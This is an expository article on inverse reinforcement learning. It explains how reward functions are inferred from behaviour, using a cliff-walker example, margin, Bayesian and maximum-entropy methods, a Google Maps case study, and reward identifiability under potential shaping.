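# Inferring human preferences when the human and the agent hold different models of the environment

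## Rewards, models of the environment, and choices

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a person's preferences from observed behaviour (see the survey by Arora and Doshi, 2018), so the designer of a machine doesn't have to write its objective by hand. Reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same aim but uses different evidence. People compare two pieces of behaviour, correct one, or stop a machine in the middle of a task, and a program estimates the objective that best explains these responses.

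For some tasks, it is extremely difficult to write a scoring rule by hand that a machine could not maximise in an unintended way. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, give the examples of a robot arm that should grasp objects safely and a language model that should always speak politely. Demonstrations are often easier to obtain. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe to be the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning, which used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade traffic and distance against hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on this estimate improved overall route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

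A driver's route reflects both what the driver likes and what the driver expects. Somebody who avoids a bridge may dislike bridges, or may wrongly believe that this one is always jammed at five o'clock. A program that watches the driver (the agent, from here on) sees the same route in both cases. Stating the problem exactly requires some notation, most of it standard in reinforcement learning.

### Markov decision processes

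The usual mathematical description of a person or machine that makes one choice after another under uncertainty is the Markov decision process. It has five parts:

- a set of states $s$, each a description of the situation at one moment;
- a set of actions $a$ available in each state;
- the dynamics $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- the reward function $r(s, a)$, a number for each state and action that stands for what the decision maker wants (some authors let it depend on the next state as well);
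- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward $t$ steps away count only $\gamma^t$ times as much as the same reward now.

"Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and action, and on nothing earlier. If every course of action ends after finitely many steps, $\gamma$ can equal 1, and then later rewards count in full.

The example used throughout is a walker who wants to reach a goal. Reaching it gives a reward of 10, each step gives a reward of −1, and there is no discounting. An edge path runs along a cliff and takes 3 steps, for a total reward of $10 - 3 = 7$. A detour stays well away from the cliff and takes 7 steps, for a total reward of $10 - 7 = 3$. The walker cannot turn back, so the only decision is which route to take at the start. In reality, the walker never slips, and every step on either route leads where the walker meant to go. The rewards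 resemble those in a grid game that Shaheen, West and Zhang built for an experiment with people in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, though their game has larger maps and a discount factor of 0.9.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule for behaving; it gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value function is the total discounted reward that somebody who follows it can expect from a given state onwards:

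$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

The optimal value $V^{*}(s)$ is the largest value that any policy achieves from $s$. Closely related is the Q-function, which scores a single action. It adds the immediate reward of the action to the value of what follows, on the supposition that all later actions are optimal:

$$Q^{*}(s, a) = r(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, V^{*}(s'), \qquad V^{*}(s) = \max_{a} Q^{*}(s, a).$$

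Together these two equations form Bellman's equation. A computer can solve it by starting from any guess at $V^{*}$ and repeatedly applying the right-hand sides. When $\gamma$ is below 1, each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the guesses converge to the only solution.

The last quantity is the advantage, $A^{*}(s, a) = Q^{*}(s, a) - V^{*}(s)$, which compares an action with the best one available. It is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. At the walker's starting point, the edge path has a Q-value of 7 and the detour has a Q-value of 3. The optimal value is therefore 7, the edge path's advantage is 0, and the detour's advantage is $-4$, so a walker who takes the detour gets 4 fewer units of reward than one who takes the edge path.

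### From behaviour back to reward

Reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, and noted that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. Skalse and Abate don't require the behaviour to be optimal. In their version, somebody computes a policy from a reward function, and the task is to recover the reward function from the policy.

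Economists have worked on a similar question for longer. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choices, to remove all reference to mental states. This was the beginning of what economists call revealed preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the approach was highly influential, but economists have largely not adopted such a radical definition. The dominant view now seems to be that a preference is a ranking in the person's mind, and that choices are evidence about this ranking only in combination with the person's beliefs. *Rationality, Preferences and Utility Theory* presents the economist's model of rational choice, in which people choose the highest-ranked action among those they believe to be feasible. For example, a shopper who prefers blueberries but buys strawberries may have thought the blueberries were sold out.

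Skalse and Abate point out that most work on eliciting preferences concerns single decisions of this sort, whereas inverse reinforcement learning deals with long sequences of decisions. Mistaken beliefs can do more harm in a long sequence, because the value of each step depends on everything the person expects to follow it. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans, writing on the Alignment Forum, therefore describe the task as inferring both the preferences and the beliefs that led to a person's actions. They were interested in the task because researchers, most notably Russell, had proposed inverse reinforcement learning as a way for AI systems to learn human values.

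Economics also has its own sequential method, dynamic discrete choice, which Rawat and Rust show rests on nearly the same mathematics. Machine-learning researchers mostly want a reward function for training a machine, while economists want to predict what people would do under conditions not yet observed. For instance, one group estimated Danish consumers' preferences from how they bought and traded cars under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, then computed what the same consumers would do under lower taxes. Both uses require the inferred reward to remain accurate outside the situations that produced the data.

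### Boltzmann rationality

Nobody can infer a reward from behaviour without assuming something about how the one produces the other. Skalse and Abate call this assumption the behavioural model. The simplest is optimality: the person always takes an action with the highest Q-value. It is brittle, because a single careless choice by the person would rule out the person's true reward function altogether. Most researchers therefore allow for noise, and the commonest way to do so is Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

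$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, Q^{*}(s, a)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta\, Q^{*}(s, a')\right)}.$$

The number $\beta \ge 0$ is the rationality parameter. *Human irrationality* (2021) explains that the choice is uniformly random at $\beta = 0$ and approaches the optimal one as $\beta$ grows without limit. A walker who knows that the edge is safe takes the edge path with probability $e^{7}/(e^{7} + e^{3})$, about 98 per cent, when $\beta = 1$, and about 60 per cent when $\beta = 0.1$. For a given $\beta$, only the difference of 4 between the two values matters, because a constant added to both cancels from the fraction. For the same reason, the advantage can replace the Q-value in the formula without changing any probability.

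The formula also applies beyond physical actions. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat almost any human response as a choice from a set of options. Each option stands for a course of behaviour by the machine, and the total reward of that behaviour replaces the Q-value. When a person compares two pieces of behaviour, those two are the options. The options are implicit when a person switches off a robot. One is the path the robot would have followed if the person had done nothing, and the other is the same path cut short, with the robot standing still from then on. Pressing the button is evidence that the person values the shortened path more. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that when the options are implicit, the agent may guess them wrongly and misread the choice.

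*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) traces the formula to work by R. Duncan Luce in 1959 and Brian Ziebart in 2010. Jeon and colleagues derive it from a person who is content with a reward that is on average within some margin $\epsilon$ of the best. Of the many patterns of choice that meet this condition, the Boltzmann pattern has the highest entropy, which means that using it adds the fewest assumptions beyond the condition itself. A wider margin corresponds to a smaller $\beta$.

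A second derivation comes from economics and assumes that the person makes no errors. Each option has, besides its value, a private bonus or penalty that the person knows and the observer does not, and the person always picks the option with the highest total. Rawat and Rust show that if these private terms are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the observer sees exactly Boltzmann choices, with $\beta$ equal to one over the scale of the private terms. Other distributions give other formulas, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists this wider class, random-utility models, among the plausible alternatives. The Gumbel distribution is appealing partly because it is convenient. Normally distributed terms would be at least as natural, but they yield no closed formula and require much more computation.

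Causal entropy maximisation, the last of the three behavioural models that Skalse and Abate count as standard, is closely related to Boltzmann rationality. Its formula for choice has the same exponential form, but the value of each action also accounts for the randomness of the person's later choices. The two models give the same probabilities for the walker, who decides only once.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes Boltzmann rationality as the standard model of human decision-making in learning from feedback, where researchers usually fix $\beta$ in advance as a measure of how noisy people are overall. But noise is a narrow explanation of why people choose badly. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* stresses that Boltzmann rationality represents an inability to optimise the true reward and does not model learning. It also can't represent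 consistent mistakes, because the highest-value option remains the most likely choice for any positive $\beta$. Another explanation is therefore needed when a person takes a worse option day after day.

### Three models of the environment

One such explanation lies in the Q-function. Its definition includes a sum over possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, so every Q-value depends on a model of the environment. This model could be one of three. The true dynamics, $T$, are the actual probabilities with which actions lead to next states. The human's model, $T_H$, is the dynamics the human believes in when choosing or judging. The agent's model is the dynamics the agent uses to interpret the human, and it equals $T$ unless otherwise noted. Michael Herman and colleagues distinguished belief from reality early on, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation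 of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016), which lists the demonstrator's reward function, the demonstrator's belief about the dynamics and the real dynamics as separate unknowns.

We have good reason to expect $T_H$ to differ from $T$. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) gives the examples of a tennis player who hits the ball into the net and a driver who skids on an icy road, both of whom may have acted sensibly given a mistaken model. It also cites a classic finding from cognitive science that people's judgements about projectiles are closer to an Aristotelian theory of motion than to Newton's, because people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia. Such errors are systematic, so averaging over many choices does not remove them.

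Standard methods nevertheless treat all three models as equal. Reddy and colleagues observe that most algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning assume the user's internal model of the dynamics is correct. Shaheen and colleagues find the same assumption in learning from human feedback, often with no sign that the researchers noticed they were making it. Economists also assume that people's subjective beliefs about the consequences of their actions match the actual probabilities, and they call this assumption "rational expectations". Rawat and Rust call it a strong assumption, but it is practical because, with enough data, an economist can estimate the true probabilities from what actually happened and then treat people's beliefs as known.

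In the example, let the walker have the same reward function as before and a false belief about the cliff. The walker thinks that the last step of the edge path carries a 10 per cent chance of a fall, and that a fall would leave a total payoff of $-100$, step costs included. On every other step $T_H$ agrees with $T$, so the detour is worth 3 under both. The edge path is worth 7 in truth, but the walker believes it to be worth

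$$0.9 \times 7 - 0.1 \times 100 = -3.7.$$

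## How a reward function is inferred from behaviour

A walker with this false belief takes the detour more than 99% of the time when $\beta = 1$. A program that watches the walker has to infer a reward function from the detour. There are four main families of methods for this, and each uses a model of the environment at a specific step in its calculation. The methods are easiest to follow when the person's beliefs are correct, so we assume for now that the walker knows the edge is safe, which means $T_H = T$.

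### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

Ng and Russell began with the most favourable case, in which the observer knows the person's whole policy $\pi$ and the person never errs. The reward depends only on the state, so it is a list $r$ with one number per state. Let $T_a$ be the matrix whose row for state $s$ holds the probabilities of the next states after action $a$, and let $T_\pi$ be the corresponding matrix for somebody who follows $\pi$. The value of the policy satisfies $V^\pi = r + \gamma T_\pi V^\pi$, and solving this equation gives

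$$V^\pi = (I - \gamma T_\pi)^{-1} r,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal if no other action has a higher Q-value in any state. Every action in a state earns the same immediate reward, so the reward drops out of the comparison. What remains, as Oh shows in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is the condition $T_\pi V^\pi \ge T_a V^\pi$. In words, the person's action must lead on average to next states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to. Substituting the expression for $V^\pi$ turns this into a condition on the reward:

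$$(T_\pi - T_a)(I - \gamma T_\pi)^{-1} r \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

This is a set of linear inequalities in $r$, one for each state and alternative action, which computers can handle easily. The dynamics appear three times. In the first bracket they determine where each action leads next, and in the second, everything that follows. All three should strictly come from the human's model $T_H$, because they describe how the person expects actions to turn out. An agent that uses $T$ instead assumes that the two models agree.

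The inequalities are usually consistent with many reward functions. Suppose an observer knows only that the walker gets some reward $g$ at the goal and pays some cost $c$ per step. The edge path is worth $g - 3c$ and the detour $g - 7c$. If the walker takes the edge path, then $g - 3c \ge g - 7c$, which simplifies to $c \ge 0$. Both routes reach the goal, so $g$ cancels and the observation does not constrain it. Even $c = 0$ is allowed. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies the inequalities for any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal.

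Ng and Russell therefore looked for a reward under which the observed actions clearly beat the alternatives. Their method adds up, over all states, the gap between the Q-value of the observed action and that of the next-best action, and subtracts a penalty for large rewards:

$$\max_r \; \sum_s \Big[ Q^\pi(s, \pi(s)) - \max_{a \ne \pi(s)} Q^\pi(s, a) \Big] - \lambda \sum_s |r(s)|.$$

The reward must also satisfy the inequalities and stay within a fixed bound. Without the bound, doubling every reward would double the total. The researcher sets the coefficient $\lambda$. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, the penalty favours simple reward functions in which most entries are zero.

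If the penalty applies to the walker's two unknown numbers, the quantity to maximise is $4c - \lambda(|g| + |c|)$. The best $g is zero$, and if $\lambda$ is below 4, the best $c$ is the largest the bound allows. This reward explains the route perfectly, but it would be useless for predicting whether the walker wants to go to the goal at all. The margin and the penalty select this reward without any further evidence about the walker.

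### Matching features

Assigning a separate reward to every state becomes impractical when there are many states, so *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* also covers rewards that are linear functions of known features. Abbeel and Ng (2004) built on this form in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their main example was highway driving, where one feature might record whether the car has just hit another car, and a second whether it is in the middle lane.

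The reward is $r(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ lists the features of a state and $w$ lists their unknown weights. The expected value of a policy is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right]$$

is the policy's list of expected feature totals. For the walker, with arrivals and steps as features, the edge path has totals of (1, 3) and the detour has totals of (1, 7). If two policies have nearly the same totals, they have nearly the same value under every set of weights of limited size. An agent can therefore perform as well as the demonstrator without learning which weights the demonstrator has. The algorithm runs as follows:

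1. Average the feature totals in the demonstrations to estimate the demonstrator's $\mu_E$. Pick any policy to start with, and compute its totals.
2. Find the weights $w$, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if this margin is at most $\epsilon$.
4. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for the reward $w \cdot \phi$, work out its feature totals, add it to the collection, and return to step 2.

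The output is a collection of policies. A person can pick an acceptable one, or the agent can choose among them at random before each run, with probabilities that bring the average feature totals within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's.

Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop stops after a limited number of rounds and that

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2} \log \frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations are enough to come within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's performance with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Here $k$ is the number of features, and the number of states does not matter. One of their tests used a grid of 128 by 128 squares with 64 features and $\gamma = 0.99$. For those settings, an error of one tenth of the largest possible return and 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives about 100,000 demonstrations. This is a worst-case guarantee, and many problems may need far fewer.

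The agent uses the dynamics in step 4, both to find the optimal policy and to predict that policy's feature totals. It doesn't need a model for the demonstrator's totals, because they are computed from what actually happened. The guarantee therefore holds even if the demonstrator makes some mistakes. If the agent's model is accurate, its policy does about as well as the demonstrator's did, measured by the demonstrator's own reward. But the agent also copies the mistakes, so if it matches a needlessly frightened walker, it will take the detour too. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that the weights the algorithm finds may not be the true ones.

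Methods that rely on a margin have trouble with inconsistent people, because there may be no reward that makes imperfect behaviour both optimal and clearly better than every alternative. Rawat and Rust report Ziebart's criticism that these methods require the demonstration to beat every alternative by a fixed margin, although real demonstrations are noisy and the features always miss something the person cared about.

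### Bayesian inference over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), dropped the demand for a single answer. Their method takes a prior probability for every candidate reward function, the dynamics, and a record of states and actions, and returns an updated probability for every candidate. Each observed action counts as a Boltzmann-rational choice. The person's policy stays fixed over time, so the probabilities of separate choices multiply:

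$$P(r \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; P(r) \prod_i \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, Q^*_r(s_i, a_i)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta\, Q^*_r(s_i, a')\right)}.$$

Each candidate reward function $r$ has its own Q-function, $Q^*_r$. The agent computes each Q-function by solving Bellman's equation, which averages over next states using the same dynamics $T$ for every candidate.

The walker provides a small example. Let there be two candidates, equally likely beforehand. Under the plain reward, the goal gives 10 and each step costs 1, as before. Under the cliff-averse reward, each of the three steps along the edge costs an extra 2, as it might for somebody who dislikes heights. The edge path is then worth $10 - 3 - 6 = 1$, and the detour is still worth 3. With $\beta = 1$, the candidates make these predictions:

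| Candidate | Value of edge path | Value of detour | Probability of edge path | Probability of detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7 | 3 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| Cliff-averse | 1 | 3 | 0.119 | 0.881 |

The agent sees the walker take the edge path once. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the plain reward becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.982}{0.5 \times 0.982 + 0.5 \times 0.119} \approx 0.89.$$

A second trip along the edge raises the probability to about 0.985. If the agent assumes a much noisier walker, with $\beta = 0.1$, the first trip raises it only to 0.57, because such a walker often takes the worse route. With $\beta = 1$, a single detour would have been stronger evidence than a single trip along the edge, giving the cliff-averse reward a probability of 0.98.

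All of these numbers depend on the dynamics. If the edge path carried a real risk of a fall and the walker knew it, the path would be worth less under both candidates, and the same trip would lead to different probabilities.

An agent that has inferred a distribution over reward functions must still choose a policy. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the one that is optimal for the average reward function under that distribution. This is because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward when the dynamics are known. After the person has been observed taking the edge path once, the average value of that path is $0.89 \times 7 + 0.11 \times 1$, or about 6.3, compared with 3 for the detour. An agent walking on this person's behalf should therefore take the edge path.

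The prior can express what the researcher expects the rewards to be. A uniform prior suits a researcher with no expectations, while a Laplace prior, which peaks sharply at zero, suits problems in which most states have little or no reward. Ramachandran and Amir showed that when the person's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's method returns the most probable reward function under a Laplace prior. The method's penalty, $\lambda \sum_s |r(s)|$, therefore acts as a prior belief that most rewards are near zero.

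With more than a few states, a computer can't list every candidate reward function. Ramachandran and Amir's program takes a random walk through the candidates, stepping to a neighbouring one with a probability that depends on how well it fits, and averages those it visits. They compared this Bayesian method with Ng and Russell's on random problems of 10 to 1,000 states. The demonstrators were simulated agents, either learners that stopped before they had found the best policy or planners that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method recovered both the rewards and the policies more accurately. The tests did not include a demonstrator with a false model of where actions lead.

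### Maximum entropy and the soft Bellman equations

Brian Ziebart and colleagues combined feature matching with a probabilistic model of choice in 2008. Many patterns of behaviour have the same average feature totals as the demonstrations, and their method picks the one with the highest entropy because it adds the fewest assumptions. When the outcome of every action is certain, the probability of a whole route under this pattern is proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

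The maximum entropy model differs from the Bayesian model once the person has more than one decision to make. Suppose the detour forks halfway into two equally long branches. In the Bayesian model, the value of setting out on the detour is still 3, so the walker takes it 1.8 per cent of the time and then chooses each branch equally often. Under maximum entropy, the three routes have weights $e^7$, $e^3$ and $e^3$, and the two branches together get 3.5 per cent. Rawat and Rust use the term label bias for the Bayesian pattern, in which routes with fewer forks get a higher probability than other routes with the same reward. Whether maximum entropy is more realistic depends on how different the branches seem to the walker. If they seem nearly the same, there is little reason for the fork to make the detour more popular.

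Chance causes a different problem. A model that assigns weights to whole histories treats good luck as something the person can partly choose. Suppose a person can take either a sure payoff of 0 or a fair bet to win or lose 5. The bet's weight is $\tfrac{1}{2}e^5 + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-5} \approx 74$, against 1 for the sure payoff, so the model predicts that people take the bet 98.7 per cent of the time, even though the two options have the same expected value. Ziebart's 2010 maximum causal entropy method removes this bias towards risk by counting only the randomness in the person's choices, not the randomness in the environment, and so predicts an even split.

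The resulting choice probabilities come from the soft Bellman equations:

$$Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s'),$$

$$V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{a} \exp\left(\beta\, Q(s, a)\right), \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = \exp\left(\beta\,[Q(s, a) - V(s)]\right).$$

These equations differ from Bellman's original equation only in the definition of $V$, where a smooth function replaces the maximum. For the walker's two original routes, with values of 7 and 3, the soft value at $\beta = 1$ is 7.02. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) shows that at this setting the soft value lies between the largest Q-value and that value plus the logarithm of the number of actions. He also proves that each application of the equations shrinks the error by a factor of $\gamma$, as in the original version.

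To fit the weights, the agent repeats three steps:

1. A backward pass solves the soft Bellman equations for the current weights and produces a policy.
2. A forward pass runs this policy through the environment and computes the feature totals to expect.
3. An update raises the weight of each feature that the demonstrator accumulated more of than the model predicts, and lowers the weight of each feature that the demonstrator accumulated less of.

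The weights that make the totals match also make the observed choices most probable, so entropy maximisation and maximum likelihood give the same answer. Standard versions use the same dynamics, $T$, in both the backward and forward passes, but the passes have different purposes. The backward pass reconstructs how the person weighed up the future, which depends on what the person believed, so it should use $T_H$. The forward pass predicts what happens when somebody acts on that plan, which depends on $T$.

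Ziebart's group tested their 2008 maximum entropy method on more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On average, the route it predicted matched 78.8 per cent of the real one, compared with 77.3 per cent for a model like the Bayesian one, 75.3 per cent for a margin method, and 72.4 per cent for predicting the quickest route. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto reproduce these results.

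### The same formula from economics

Economists had derived the soft Bellman equations earlier in a different way. In 1987, John Rust extended the model of private bonuses and penalties to sequences of decisions. In each period, every action $a$ has a new bonus or penalty, called its taste shock $\varepsilon(a)$, and the person takes the action with the largest $Q(s, a) + \varepsilon(a)$.

A person who plans ahead doesn't know future shocks, but does know that there will be a choice among shocked options. The value of reaching a state is therefore the expected maximum of $Q(s, a) + \varepsilon(a)$. If the shocks are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution with mean zero and scale $1/\beta$, this expected maximum is exactly

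$$\frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_a \exp\left(\beta\, Q(s, a)\right),$$

which is the soft value again. Kang uses the fact that the largest of several independent Gumbel variables with the same scale is itself a Gumbel variable. He then proves that a person with taste shocks and a person who gains a bonus for entropy have the same Q-function and the same choice probabilities, so no record of states and actions, however long, can tell them apart.

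The two accounts still differ on why the same person acts differently on different days. In the economic account, the person has a reason each time that the observer doesn't know. Rawat and Rust describe the maximum-entropy account as one in which the person directly prefers to randomise, but they find it unclear why anybody would care about the entropy of their own behaviour. Entropy may measure the effort of finding out about the options, but the result they cite for this covers only a single choice. The Bayesian method instead treats the variation as error.

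The disagreement matters once an agent acts on what it has inferred. Take a walker with $\beta = 0.1$, who uses the edge path 60 per cent of the time. If the variation is error, the walker gets an average reward of 5.4, and an assistant that always made the walker take the edge path would raise this to 7. If the variation comes from taste shocks, the walker already averages 12.1, because each day's choice takes that day's shocks into account, and the same assistant would cut the average to 7.

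Rust's estimation method, the nested fixed-point algorithm, has two loops. The inner loop solves the soft Bellman equations for a trial reward $r_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, and the outer loop adjusts the parameters to make the data as probable as possible. The quantity it maximises is

$$\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; T(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}).$$

The dynamics appear explicitly in the second factor, as the probability of what actually happened, and implicitly in $\pi_\theta$, as the forecast the person uses to choose actions. Under rational expectations, the same $T$ appears in both places.

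Some newer methods never estimate $T$. They use recorded triples of state, action and next state directly in the calculation, which helps when the environment is too complicated to model. But the recorded next states come from the real world, and the calculation treats them as what the person expected. Rawat and Rust therefore conclude that these methods also implicitly assume rational expectations.

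### Route preferences in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) shows how these families perform on real behaviour at a large scale. Its road network has about 200 million states, each a segment of road, and the actions are turns. Each turn always leads to the same next segment, so the map fully specifies the dynamics. The training data contained 110 million trips by people using navigation. The largest reward function had 360 million parameters, including a separate one for every link in the network.

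The researchers learned a reward rather than a policy because preferences about roads carry over from one destination to another, while a policy for reaching the airport doesn't help with reaching the station. They could also compute the rewards once, store them, and use a fast search to answer each request.

The improvement of 16 to 24 per cent is the relative increase in the share of predicted routes that exactly match the driver's route, compared with a baseline that uses travel times and hand-tuned penalties. For driving worldwide, this share rose from 43 to 50 per cent, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 15.9 per cent. The gain for mopeds and other two-wheelers was 24.1 per cent, but only in selected test areas, because Google had no worldwide data for these vehicles.

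In the nine metropolitan areas that the researchers used for comparison, the shares of exactly matched driving routes were:

| Method | Simple linear reward | Neural network plus a number for every link |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 42.4% | 46.8% |
| Bayesian | 45.2% | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2% | 50.1% |
| Google's combined method | 45.5% | 50.3% |

The hand-tuned baseline scored 42.7 per cent. Margin methods did worst, as they had in Pittsburgh, but the Bayesian and maximum-entropy methods scored almost the same. A more flexible reward function improved every method by more than four percentage points, far more than switching between the Bayesian and maximum-entropy methods did.

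Google's combined method assumes that a traveller considers all possible routes for the next $H$ turns and only the single best route after that. It becomes a margin method when $H = 0$, the Bayesian method when $H = 1$, and maximum entropy when $H$ is unlimited. With $H = 10$, it gave the most accurate routes and trained 70 per cent faster than maximum entropy. The researchers suggest that travellers may plan in this mixed way, though a better fit to the routes is only indirect evidence of how people think.

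A shared model is more plausible here than in many applications, because people with navigation switched on have often seen Google's travel time estimates. Even so, the agent's map sometimes contained errors that the drivers did not share. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the program gave the gated segment a large positive reward. In Spokane, the map showed a road as drivable although posts blocked it, and the program gave the blocked segment a large negative reward.

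Both adjustments improved the recommended routes, but they misdescribe what people want. Nobody in Nottingham likes the gate, and drivers in Spokane avoid the posts because they can't drive through them. If the city removed the posts, the stored reward would still route drivers around the open road.

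## Different rewards that produce the same behaviour

The gate in Nottingham and the posts in Spokane misled Google's program because its map was wrong. A perfect map would have prevented both errors, but it would not have been enough to determine what drivers want. Even if an agent knows the human's model, that model is correct, and the agent has watched the person long enough to know the probability of every action in every state, many reward functions still fit the person's behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the reward function partially identifiable in this case.

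A person is soft-optimal if the soft Bellman equations describe their choices. For a soft-optimal person, potential shaping and next-state redistribution generate all the reward functions that fit those choices. Both operations are easiest to define for a reward $r(s, a, s')$ that may depend on the next state.

### Potential shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and change the reward to

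$$r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Adding $\gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the person's reward for each move from state $s$ to state $s'$ does not change which policy is best. When the discounted rewards are summed over a trajectory, the added terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state and so is the same for every policy. If the task ends, the potential $\Phi$ must be zero in the final state for this to hold.

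The choice probabilities of a soft-optimal person don't change either. Suppose that shaping lowers each soft value $V(s)$ by $\Phi(s)$. The new Q-value is then

$$r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s') - \Phi(s')] = Q(s, a) - \Phi(s),$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the average of the original reward over next states. All the Q-values in a state fall by $\Phi(s)$, which lowers the soft value by $\Phi(s)$ too, as supposed. Since the soft Bellman equations have only one solution, this is it. Choice probabilities depend only on $Q - V$, where the potential cancels.

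Suppose a bench halfway along the walker's detour has a potential of 5 and every other state has a potential of 0. The step that reaches the bench now earns $-1 + 5 = 4$, the step that leaves it earns $-1 - 5 = -6$, and the detour is still worth 3. An observer therefore can't tell a walker who doesn't care about benches from one who likes reaching them and dislikes leaving them just as much.

### Next-state redistribution

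Next-state redistribution, which Skalse and Abate call S'-redistribution, changes the rewards for the possible outcomes of an action but keeps their average:

$$\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, r'(s, a, s') = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, r(s, a, s') \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

A Q-value depends on the immediate reward only through this average, so redistribution does not change any Q-values or the behaviour of anyone who chooses actions by them.

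Suppose one step of the detour ends on dry ground half the time and in a puddle half the time. The walker doesn't mind puddles, so the reward is −1 either way. Rewards of 4 for dry ground and −6 for the puddle have the same average, so the detour is still worth 3 and the walker behaves the same.

Outcomes that never happen have no weight in the average. The walker never slips in reality and knows it, so the total payoff after a fall on the last step, including step costs, could be −100 or 1,000 without affecting any choice.

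### What one environment reveals

Redistribution drops out of sight if the reward is written as $r(s, a)$, already averaged over next states. What remains is potential shaping. Hold the dynamics, the discount factor and $\beta$ fixed. Two reward functions $r_1$ and $r_2$ then produce the same soft-optimal policy if and only if some potential $\Phi$ satisfies

$$r_2(s, a) - r_1(s, a) = \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

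Kang credits this identification theorem to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who proved it for dynamic discrete choice in 2002, and to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, who proved it for entropy-regularised decisions in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021).

The calculation above covers the "if". For the "only if", take the logarithm of the soft policy and solve for the reward:

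$$r(s, a) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s').$$

The observer knows everything on the right-hand side except $V$. Two rewards that share a policy can therefore differ only through their soft values, and the difference between the rewards is potential shaping with $\Phi = V_1 - V_2$. Cao and colleagues proved that every choice of $V$ gives a reward function that produces the observed policy, so the behaviour contains no information about $V$.

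Counting unknowns also shows that the policy doesn't determine the reward. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, which is $n$ too few. On a grid of 100 squares with four actions, the observer would have to work out 400 numbers from 300.

The theorem relies on the person's choices being noisy. If a walker takes the edge path 98.2 per cent of the time and $\beta = 1$, the observer can calculate that the two routes differ in value by 4. If the walker never erred, the observer could conclude only that the edge path is at least as good. The observer must also know $\beta$, because doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves the policy unchanged. Finally, the theorem assumes that the behavioural model is correct, an assumption that Skalse and Abate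 examine separately.

### When the ambiguity matters

An agent that will act in the same environment can use any of the compatible rewards. They all rank the available policies in the same order, so the agent ends up with the same plan.
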